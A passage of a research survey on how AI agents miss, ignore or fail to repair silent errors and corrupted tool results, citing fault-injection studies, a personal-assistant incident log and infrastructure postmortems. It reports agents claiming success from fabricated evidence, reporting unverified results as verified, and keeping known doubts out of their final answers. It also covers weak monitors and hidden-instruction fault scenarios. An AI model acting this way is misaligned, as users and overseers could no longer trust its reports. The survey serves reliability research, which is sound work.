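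The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. A separate category, acting before doing basic checks, accounts for only 3.7%, but checks were missing more often than that because the agent could also have tested its false premises.

In one such run, the agent had to set up a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, but the machine could not find sudo. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder inside its home directory instead. It then set the access rules and confirmed that they were right, but the folder was in the wrong place. The home directory was the administrator's own, so the agent almost certainly had the necessary rights all along. Its check of the access rules did not test its false assumption that it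 lacked permission.

The breakdown by Wang and colleagues is similar. In 40 of the 95 runs, the failure began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In 25, it began when an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a verification it had not performed. In ten, an agent misread or dropped an observation. Only eight failures began in a tool's interface or the external environment. In some of the runs where an agent made something up, it passed a tool a placeholder, such as a dummy access key for a map service, and the tool then reported success.

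These two studies don't establish that wrong tool results are rare in everyday use. Both used benchmark runs, and people who build benchmarks generally try to give agents tools that work. Annotators may also miss wrong results. If nothing in a trajectory contradicts a wrong exchange rate of 4.98, the agent appears to have looked up a rate and used it properly, and the annotator may blame a later step. An annotator who knows the correct final answer is more likely to notice the error, but still has to recognise which of many plausible inputs was wrong.

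The measured delays may therefore not carry over to wrong tool results. Once a false exchange rate is in the agent's history, the agent builds on it just as it would on a false assumption. However, something in the environment often contradicts a false assumption about it, like the message that sudo was missing. Nothing may contradict a wrong figure from a tool until the agent looks at another source, so the error could stay hidden longer than the mistakes in these studies.

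### Warnings that nobody acts on

In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues traced (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the final output, as the purchase order does in the invoice run. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error began. Yet in 60 of the 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

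Noticing a problem did not reliably lead to a repair. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and the system responded in some way in 34. None of the responses removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the system made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old one, and the same problem came back in another form. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the final failure, so even a complete repair of the main error might not have prevented it.

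Wang and colleagues also asked whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in each run. Their annotator judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would probably have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

The 88% comes only from failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. Suppose that agents came across contradicting evidence in 1,000 runs and used it to correct themselves in 900. Most of those 900 runs would succeed and be left out of a collection of failures. In nearly all of the remaining 100, the evidence would have gone unused, even though agents had used it in 900 of the 1,000 runs. This selection also partly explains why the collection contains no complete repairs, because a run with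 a complete repair would often have succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues also had successful runs to compare with the failed ones. Signals of an error appeared about equally often in both, in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with these signals, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

Part of the difference between failed and successful runs probably comes from how responses were counted. In a failed run, a response counted only if it came before the run became unrecoverable, and the median window for a fix was one step. A successful run never becomes unrecoverable, so its agent had the whole run in which to respond. Difficult tasks may also make an agent less likely to respond well and less likely to succeed. The comparison is consistent with the idea that acting on signals rescues runs, but it can't show how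 many failed runs a quicker response would have saved.

Recognising an error and recovering from it are separate problems in other collections too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, which used language models to judge the runs, reports that 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never recovered, but the agent's reasoning never flagged the error in only 38.5% of them.

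In 28% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks after the run could no longer be saved. These checks came too late to help, which bears on whether more checking would reduce failures. The category is partly circular, because a check that led to a successful correction would have shown that the run was still recoverable. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some stage claimed success based on made-up evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began when the run became unrecoverable or later. A user who trusted the agent's closing message would then learn of the failure even later.

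To test whether an outside observer could do better than the agent, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without its outcome, and asked whether the run was already past the point of recovery. They used 2,659 such openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged only 18.2% of the lost runs when it knew just the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. It raised an alarm before the run became unrecoverable in fewer than one in ten failures.

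The requirements helped the monitor most when the error broke them. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises. It rose only from 38% to 42% for environment errors, since those tend to show in the agent's behaviour anyway. A monitor of the invoice run would have had the same difficulty, because a bill for 49,800 ringgit doesn't look odd to an observer who doesn't know the agreed price. However, the monitor in this experiment could only read. It couldn't look up a rate or open a file, so we can infer little from its low recall about an observer that can make its own checks.

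### Failures that go unnoticed for weeks

An agent's failure can remain hidden after the run ends. Wu describes an assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, keeps notes, and sends its owner digests and answers over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu runs it with help from Claude. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, the assistant had 22 incidents in which it was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. These failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days.

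One night, a malformed character in scraped text broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error code. A logging function wrote its messages to the same channel as its results, so the next program saved the error text as if it came from the notes of the assistant's owner. Another model, assigned to find common themes in that material, then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The assistant sent the analysis to its owner in a routine digest, with no sign that an error had occurred.

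Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the damage and a concealer that hides it. In the false digest, the malformed character was the trigger and the misdirected logging was an amplifier. Wu advises repairing amplifiers and concealers first, because another malformed character will always turn up. The decisive repair here was sending the log messages to a separate channel.

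The 13-hour silence began when the agent finished a task and saved a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserved that file for a special purpose, though its name looked harmless. Any text in the file caused the model to answer with a fixed code word when it had nothing to report, and another component removed the code word from outgoing messages. The owner's messages therefore received no visible reply, although each component was working as designed.

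The longest case concerned backups to an external disk. The operating system was denying access to both the scheduled backup job and the tools Wu was using to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. The coding agent's empty reply at step 2 was misleading in the same way. The 60 days include time spent on diagnosis as well as detection, since Wu also calls the case a 60-day investigation and describes several weeks spent testing and rejecting six explanations.

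A person noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the assistant had sent and finding it odd, for instance because a digest seemed shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual pieces of code, found almost none of them. As Wu acknowledges, this comparison is unfair to the tests, because any problem they caught would never have become a silent incident. The owner was also unusually attentive and set aside half an hour each week just to look at the output.

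Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's automatic audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit could not have fully caught any of them, and in 12 cases it had no check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the same class of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. Such checks are good at stopping a known failure from recurring, but they are of limited help to an agent that has just received a wrong value it has never seen before.

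The failures that went unnoticed longest were in places that no test covered, such as operating system settings or differences between the jobs listed and the jobs actually running. Similarly, errors in the VAX's memory lasted longest in regions that programs seldom read. But Wu's record covers only one system, and Wu and Claude, who operate it, also classified the incidents. The record omits failures that were still unnoticed when the study ended, so the longest delays may exceed 60 days.

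### Bugs that another change had hidden

A fault in the software beneath an agent can stay masked for months. In August and September 2025, several Claude models gave worse answers than usual, partly because of a bug in the compiler that prepares their software for Google's TPU chips, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A model ranks the candidates for the next piece of text by probability. A fast approximate version of this ranking sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the chip was handling together.

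In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a different symptom, in which the most probable candidate occasionally went missing. Unknown to them, the workaround also hid the ranking bug. In late August 2025 they removed it as part of a rewrite because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and the ranking bug began to affect users. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but the dates in Anthropic's account, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September, span about ten days.

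The bug had been present for at least eight months or so before it did visible harm. Someone who compared the complaints with a list of recent changes would have blamed the August rewrite. Undoing the rewrite stopped the harm, but the rewrite had only exposed a fault in the compiler.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). A model's ability to correct itself can therefore make an underlying fault harder to find. If the model recovers from most of the resulting mistakes, its scores barely change, and the remaining failures look like ordinary variation.

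The bug was also hard to reproduce. Its effects depended on the operations that ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty from the perspective of Google's compiler team. A program with this kind of bug finishes without an error message, and the damage appears as a weaker model or unstable training. Adding instructions to inspect the intermediate values may change the compiled program so much that the bug disappears.

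Cano and colleagues look for such bugs by running the same computation in two ways and comparing the results. Their methods have led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. In one case, they were already working on a fix when a customer reported that a search system had been losing about 30% of its top results without any warning. The comparison needs tolerances and carefully chosen inputs, because two correct programs can differ slightly in rounding. They write that even 5% false alarms can make engineers stop paying attention.

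On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to delete its old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

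The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic at first could not reproduce the problems users reported, either in its evaluations or in its staff's everyday use of the product. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April.

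## What agents do with corrupted tool results

Experimenters can plant an error themselves so that they don't have to judge afterwards where it began. Typically, a small program between the agent and its tools lets each call go through but alters a result before the agent reads it. The experimenters then know which value is wrong, when it arrived and what it should have been, and they can run the same task unaltered for comparison.

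*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could spot wrong tool outputs that came without an error message. The tests included a deliberately faulty calculator. According to Kraishan's summary in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the models often accepted the wrong outputs, but a short warning in the prompt made them better at spotting errors.

Those models only had to accept or reject an output when asked. An agent in the middle of a task isn't asked whether it trusts the exchange rate. To avoid sending the wrong invoice, it has to notice that 4.98 might be wrong, check the rate elsewhere, believe the second source over the first, and correct both its note and the total. It can fail at any of these four steps, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. An agent that routinely checks every result can skip the first step.

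### Noticing

Kraishan tested three pairs of models. Each pair had a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before acting, and an ordinary model from the same family. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings, for a total of 1,920 trials.

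In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong. The call timed out, the tool was no longer available, a parameter had been renamed, or the call succeeded but returned a wrong value. The software created wrong values by changing a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. A language model that was not told which trials were faulty then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

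Agents detected the three explicit faults at almost the same rate, 91.2 to 91.6%, although these faults call for quite different responses. The detection rate for wrong values was 58.8%, but agents also objected to 26.8% of correct results. If they object to that share of results regardless of content, they really detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Most of the altered numbers were also much further off than the exchange rate in the invoice run.

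Kraishan then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tried only one sentence, on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result is weak evidence against prompting in general.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had more success with a fuller warning in *When Tools Fail*. They tested nine models on ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked, but 5.75% when a tool silently returned a wrong result on its first call. A prompt that warned of tool failures and described how to recover from them raised that 5.75% to 27.75%, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.75% to 43.25%.

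Some wrong results in ToolMaze, such as Zhu and colleagues' example of a negative stock count, may be easy to recognise once an agent is looking for them. A warning would probably help less with a wrong but plausible number. Even with the warning, agents recovered on average from 81% of one-off explicit faults but only about 28% of one-off silent ones, although calling the tool again would have been enough to recover from either kind.

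This skill seems to grow more slowly than general ability. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in success on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points in recovery, though a trend based on six models is rough. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), with 15,456 test cases, also reports that models with high scores on working tools do much worse when there are faults, especially in what the tools return.

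### Truncated data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on a real file system, small databases and a local web server. The agents used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 2,100 faulted runs covered 30 tasks and nine kinds of fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the right one and classified it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure.

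| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data means the tool returns an incomplete result without any warning. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the correct total was 48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, since the agent had correctly added up every row it received. The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the result was a single row that could not be cut.

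Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it, without retrying or remarking on it, and bases its answer on it. The retry counts are evidence against another explanation they had considered, in which agents retry until they run out of steps and then make something up. Among persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. A repeat would have returned the same damaged data, so these counts are some evidence of how rarely agents were suspicious, but they don't show whether a retry would have helped.

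A second experiment gives better evidence because Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 25% of runs with partial data and in none when the tool returned a refusal.

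Instructing agents never to invent a value lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that does not know rows are missing has no reason to think it is inventing anything.

Their main remedy is a monitor. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches each run and can advise the agent once an error message has appeared. Before the final answer goes out, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main values appear in the tool outputs and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. A language model then judges only whether the answer addresses the right question. If the answer fails, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and its 118 vetoes included 46 of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

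The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. These runs usually had no error message to trigger the monitor, and it never acted in 224 of the 324. The final tests don't help much either, because a total computed from half the rows matches those rows. The wrong invoice would also pass, since 4.98 appears in a tool output and 10,000 times 4.98 is 49,800.

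### Doubts that stay out of the answer

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong values end up in final answers. They tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and several versions of Qwen3. The agents answered factual questions with a web search, summarised documents with a second language model, and did arithmetic with a program that runs code.

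Yang and colleagues changed only the part of each tool's result that mattered for the answer. For example, a search for the German chancellor might return a former one, and a summary might misstate a paper's main claim. The code tool's numbers were off by 1 to 100%, sometimes with the sign reversed. The last column of the table covers only items that the model had answered correctly without any tool.

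| Tool | Wrong value in the final answer | Same, on items the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Deferring to a search engine is often sensible because a model's knowledge goes out of date, but the models also deferred more than half the time on facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. Outdated knowledge is an even weaker reason to defer in arithmetic. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems unaided, but it adopted the tool's wrong number on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on only 7.1%.

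Agents accepted wildly wrong values less often. They accepted an unrelated search answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, in 12.6% of cases, and an arithmetic result that was off by a factor of two or more in 24.5%. Yang and colleagues also tested four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) on a subset of the search questions. Each adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers.

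Many of these agents had noticed a problem. Most made more tool calls when the results were wrong, especially in arithmetic. The two Qwen3 reasoning models make their full reasoning available. When they reported the tool's wrong arithmetic result, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and had stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a wrong value warned the user. Muse Glimmer gave most of those warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

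The source of a number also affects whether a model accepts it. Six models adopted wrong arithmetic results in 40.2% of cases when a tool returned them, but in 1.8% when the same outputs came as information from the user. The two conditions also differ in whether the model can call tools, so trust in the tool may not explain the whole gap. There was no such gap with search results.

Models may also hold usable information about corruption without acting on it. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three open-weight models just after the first arithmetic result, and the classifiers distinguished correct from corrupted results almost perfectly. Shifting the models' activity in the direction associated with corruption usually made them adopt fewer wrong values, but large enough shifts also made all three less accurate when the tool was right.

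Prompts slightly reduced how often models adopted corrupted results. An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling models to compare results with their existing knowledge lowered the rate in search slightly more, to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%.

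### Reasoning before acting

Across all four kinds of fault, Kraishan found that reasoning models, despite thinking for longer, treated results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. But they changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally often.

Two other studies found, by contrast, that agents did better when they reasoned. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, both sizes of Qwen3 adopted fewer plausible wrong values from every tool when they reasoned first. For the smaller model, the adoption rate in search was 63.1% with reasoning and 81.9% without. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with partial data it rose from 38% to 52%.

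The disagreement may partly come from how the results were measured. Kraishan's judge read what the agent said after the tool call, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as not noticing. Agents do keep quiet in this way, as the Qwen3 models did when they worked out the right number but reported the wrong one. The difference Kraishan found is also clear only for Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1 had a separate handicap because it sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which never ran. Reasoning probably helps agents resist wrong values, but a reasoning model can still doubt a value without saying so.

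### Four checking policies

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 mathematics problems under four policies:

- No check: the agent solves the problem with its tools and submits.
- Forced reflection: after the agent submits, the software asks it to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, and to submit again.
- Optional reviewer: the agent may ask a fresh copy of the model, which sees only the problem and the disputed result.
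- Optional test: the agent may call a tool that tests the result by a different method, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

The software corrupted at most one tool result per problem. In the table, accuracy covers only the problems with a corrupted result. An agent can check a result by repeating the calculation, using another method or calling the verifier provided. False distrust is the share of uncorrupted trials in which the agent flagged a correct tool result as wrong.

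| Policy | Accuracy, Haiku 4.5 | Accuracy, Sonnet 5 | Trials with a check | False distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% | not reported | not applicable |
| Forced reflection | 100% | 100% | 90.9% | 3.2% |
| Optional reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 68.5% | 0% |
| Optional test | 79.3% | 84.6% | 74.5% | 0% |

The 3.2% is one trial in 31 for each model, and neither trial turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The checking rates are the closest these results come to a detection rate, but they aren't quite the same, because some agents recalculated and fixed the answer without saying that the tool had been wrong.

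Under the two optional policies, the difficulty was getting agents to check at all. They called the reviewer in 7 of 54 corrupted trials and the testing tool in 19 of 55, and most of their other checks were spontaneous. Agents with an optional reviewer were right in all 37 trials where they checked in any way, and in 6 of the 17 where they did not. In one case, Sonnet 5 had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. The tool returned 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. The agent correctly calculated the sum as 7,240, but wrote that its remainder was 0 and submitted without consulting the reviewer.

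Those success rates probably overstate how much the checks help, since agents may check mainly when an error is easy to see. The forced policy also had advantages, because in 11 of its 55 corrupted trials the agent repeated the same call, which now returned the right value, and the problems are easy enough to solve without a tool. The gain from forced reflection is statistically significant for Haiku 4.5 but, with so few problems, falls just short of significance for Sonnet 5.

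Forced reflection worked, although Kraishan's instruction to check every result had not. The difference could be due to timing. Kraishan's instruction was in the prompt from the start, and an agent could ignore it, whereas the reflection question came after the agent had answered and required a response before it could finish. However, the tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

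### Whether the check changes the answer

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied what agents do after a check. Their test, ToxicBench, consists of data-analysis tasks on very small tables. The software alters what a tool returns but never the table itself, so an agent can still find the right answer by going back to the rows. In one task, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. Checking whether the amount is plausible would not reveal the error, because the amount is correct.

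When tool results were corrupted, the success rate of GPT-based agents on 118 tasks fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, depending on the software framework around the model. In smaller comparisons, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B all did worse on numerical tasks when a tool result was wrong.

Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at each of the 118 tasks, in three versions. With a single attempt, it had solved 89% of the corrupted tasks. It solved all of them when it started again from scratch, 90% when it received its first answer with an instruction to verify it, and 97% when it also had a checklist of possible errors. The 90% may be too low, because on a sample of 20 tasks human readers accepted every answer from that version, while the automatic scorer accepted only 80%. Even so, instructions to verify gave no clear advantage over a fresh start. The corruption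 occurred only once, so any second attempt could work with clean results.

A controlled version of the experiment separated the effect of the instruction from that of the evidence. On 24 tasks with public data, the agents first received corrupted results and got every answer wrong. Some then started again, while others reviewed their first attempt. When the second round of evidence was clean, 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. None did when the second round was also corrupted. The quality of the evidence decided the outcome, and the agents readily accepted clean evidence even when they could still see their earlier wrong answer.

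When corruption could recur at any call, agents adopted a wrong answer after checking in 101 of 1,572 runs. Most of these agents were not ignoring good evidence, because in 78 of the runs every check had also returned corrupted data. In the other 23, at least one check was clean, but the automatic scorer could find the correct answer in what the check returned in only one run.

Longer tasks give agents more chances to lose a correction. Zhang and colleagues gave ten models 167 sets of recorded histories from online-shopping workflows, which ended with a correct value, a silently wrong one or an explicit failure. Silent errors cut success roughly in half and were harder for agents to handle than explicit failures. Agents often failed to recognise the wrong value, and those that did recognise it did not reliably call its source again. Some retrieved the right value but did not use it in the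 final answer. A small addition called a State Checker made agents notice wrong values and refetch them more often, but final success improved only slightly.

### Warnings that agents override

Agents can't detect some faults by reading the result, however carefully they read it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, study services that silently ignore part of a request. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, 50 of them blood. An agent asks how many human blood samples there are but slightly misnames the filter for blood, so the service ignores that filter and returns 120 instead of 50. They tested 15 public research services and found silent failures in 11. The worst count was 691 times too large.

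Extra queries can expose such a fault. If $N(A)$ is the number of records that meet condition $A$, then a correct service must satisfy

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A).$$

In the example, the sum should be 50 + 70 = 120. A service that ignores $B$ returns 120 for both queries, so the sum is 240. This shows that something is wrong but not what the right count is.

Dip and colleagues built counting tasks in which this kind of fault recurs on every call. They ran this test automatically and varied what happened after a count failed. The table shows the share of faulty runs that ended with a wrong count for seven open-weight models (including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick) and three versions of GPT-5.6.

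| After a failed test | Open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| The software withholds the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A warning alone hardly changed what the open-weight models did. In a related setup, a language model with access to the test results flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. After a warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. The scoring counts a wrong number with a caveat as simply wrong, which is a little unfair to the agents that gave one. Still, the agents seem to have partly believed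 the warning without acting on it, apparently because the task asked for a number. Allowing them to give no number made a large difference for most models.

Withholding the count works for every model, but the open-weight models then declined to answer in 95.8% of faulty runs, and their share of correct answers in those runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Their accuracy on tasks without faults did not fall. In a test of six new kinds of fault, done without running a model, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults keep the sums consistent. Software that tried to repair the counts instead did worse, marking 49 wrong counts as verified.

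The GPT-5.6 models could also run the test themselves when told to, and then gave wrong counts in only 2.5 to 6.9% of faulty runs. But their accuracy on fault-free tasks dropped to 15–29%, probably because they refused to answer most questions.

Less specific checks caught very little. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that learns what normal results look like and attaches a warning to unusual ones. When Dip and colleagues tested it, 72.2% of answers were still wrong, because a wrong count usually looks normal. Exchange rates also have an exact relation that can be checked, since the dollar-to-ringgit rate multiplied by the ringgit-to-dollar rate should be about 1. But a tool that derives both rates from the same wrong figure would pass that test.

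### Corruption that arrives early

In most of these experiments the wrong value arrives near the start of a short task, and the agent needs it almost at once.

| Study | When the wrong value arrives | Length of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Median of step 2 | Median of 7 calls in the model solutions |
| Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi | First tool call in 96.4% of corrupted trials | One short problem |
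| Kaynar and colleagues | First call to a chosen tool | At least 2 to 7 calls |
| Zhu and colleagues | First call to a chosen tool | 5 to 11 calls on average |
| Tao and Yin | First result the software can alter, in the main experiment | At most 10 steps per attempt |

The results are mostly about whether agents accept a wrong value when they first see it. Kraishan's judge read only the agent's next message, so it would have missed any doubt the agent expressed later. Zhang and colleagues place the error inside a longer workflow, but the agent takes over at the point where the wrong value appears. In Yang and colleagues' tests that combine two tools, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20 and 26% when both tools were corrupted. However, the agent used a fact from a search or a summary directly in a calculation, with no other work in between.

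A longer gap could help, because an agent with more steps ahead of it has more chances to meet evidence like the purchase order that the invoice agent comes across at step 27. It could also hurt, because by step 19 the exchange rate is just a line in the agent's notes, and the agent may trust that line more than it trusted the tool.

The study with the longest gaps and the newest models looks at agents' own mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 consecutive requests. The agents handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by earlier requests. On average they completed 95% of individual requests and 51% of chains. That drop is less dramatic than it looks, because twenty independent requests with a 95% chance each would all succeed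 only 36% of the time.

Agents failed a request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from their own code, which contained hidden mistakes, than when they started from the developers' correct code. They eventually fixed only 14 to 33% of the failing tests. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

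These mistakes could stay in the code for many requests, but Cuadron and Gupta did not control when a later request would first depend on one. The injection experiments didn't control this either, since none of them kept the wrong value the same while delaying its first use.

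## How to inject a fault whose effect comes later

An experiment on delay has to plant the same wrong value at different distances from its first use. Distance is the number of steps from the arrival of a tool result to its first use. In the invoice run, the exchange rate arrives at step 3 and the agent multiplies by it at step 19, so the distance is 16. Methods for this already exist, although researchers developed them for other purposes.

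### Replaying a run with one result changed

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes an injection program that runs an agent up to three times on the same task. In the clean run, the tools work normally and the program records each response, along with the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call. In the faulted run, the agent starts again, and the program returns the recorded response for each call that matches the record, except for one chosen call, whose response it alters. If the agent then makes calls that are not in the record, those calls go to the real tools. A third run repeats the fault with a possible remedy in place.

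Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The best configuration passed 105 and the weakest 77.

| Kind of fault | Examples | Passed, all five configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, permission denied | 184 of 200 |
| Data quality | Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | 95 of 200 |
| Security | Hidden instruction, false claim | 184 of 200 |

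In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of a 2024 figure of 1.43 billion. The tool's response includes the year, but three of the five configurations presented the old number as current. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. They didn't help with stale data, where its score went from 4 to 3, because a stale number doesn't trigger a retry.

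Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis. They re-ran 36 scenarios and got identical verdicts, but they capped runs at ten steps and did not vary the distance between a fault and its first use.

AgentCheck replays only the tool calls and runs the model live from the first step, so the model may reach the altered result by a different route each time. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) also record the model's replies. Their "cut-point replay" takes some calls from the record and runs the others live. It matches calls to recorded replies by position, so the third call to the model gets the third recorded reply. The replay stops with an error if the number of replayed calls doesn't match the record, but it can miss a change in their order. Chawla and Koul built the system to test repairs to an agent's software and evaluated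 it with simulated models, so they did not show how well it works with real ones.

The machine's state must also match the record. If a replay only returns recorded responses, the files the agent wrote in the clean run won't exist when the live part begins. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate desktop computers, instead repeats the recorded actions on a fresh copy of the machine, with automatic updates and notifications switched off. Each replay must reproduce the recorded state.

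### Setting the distance

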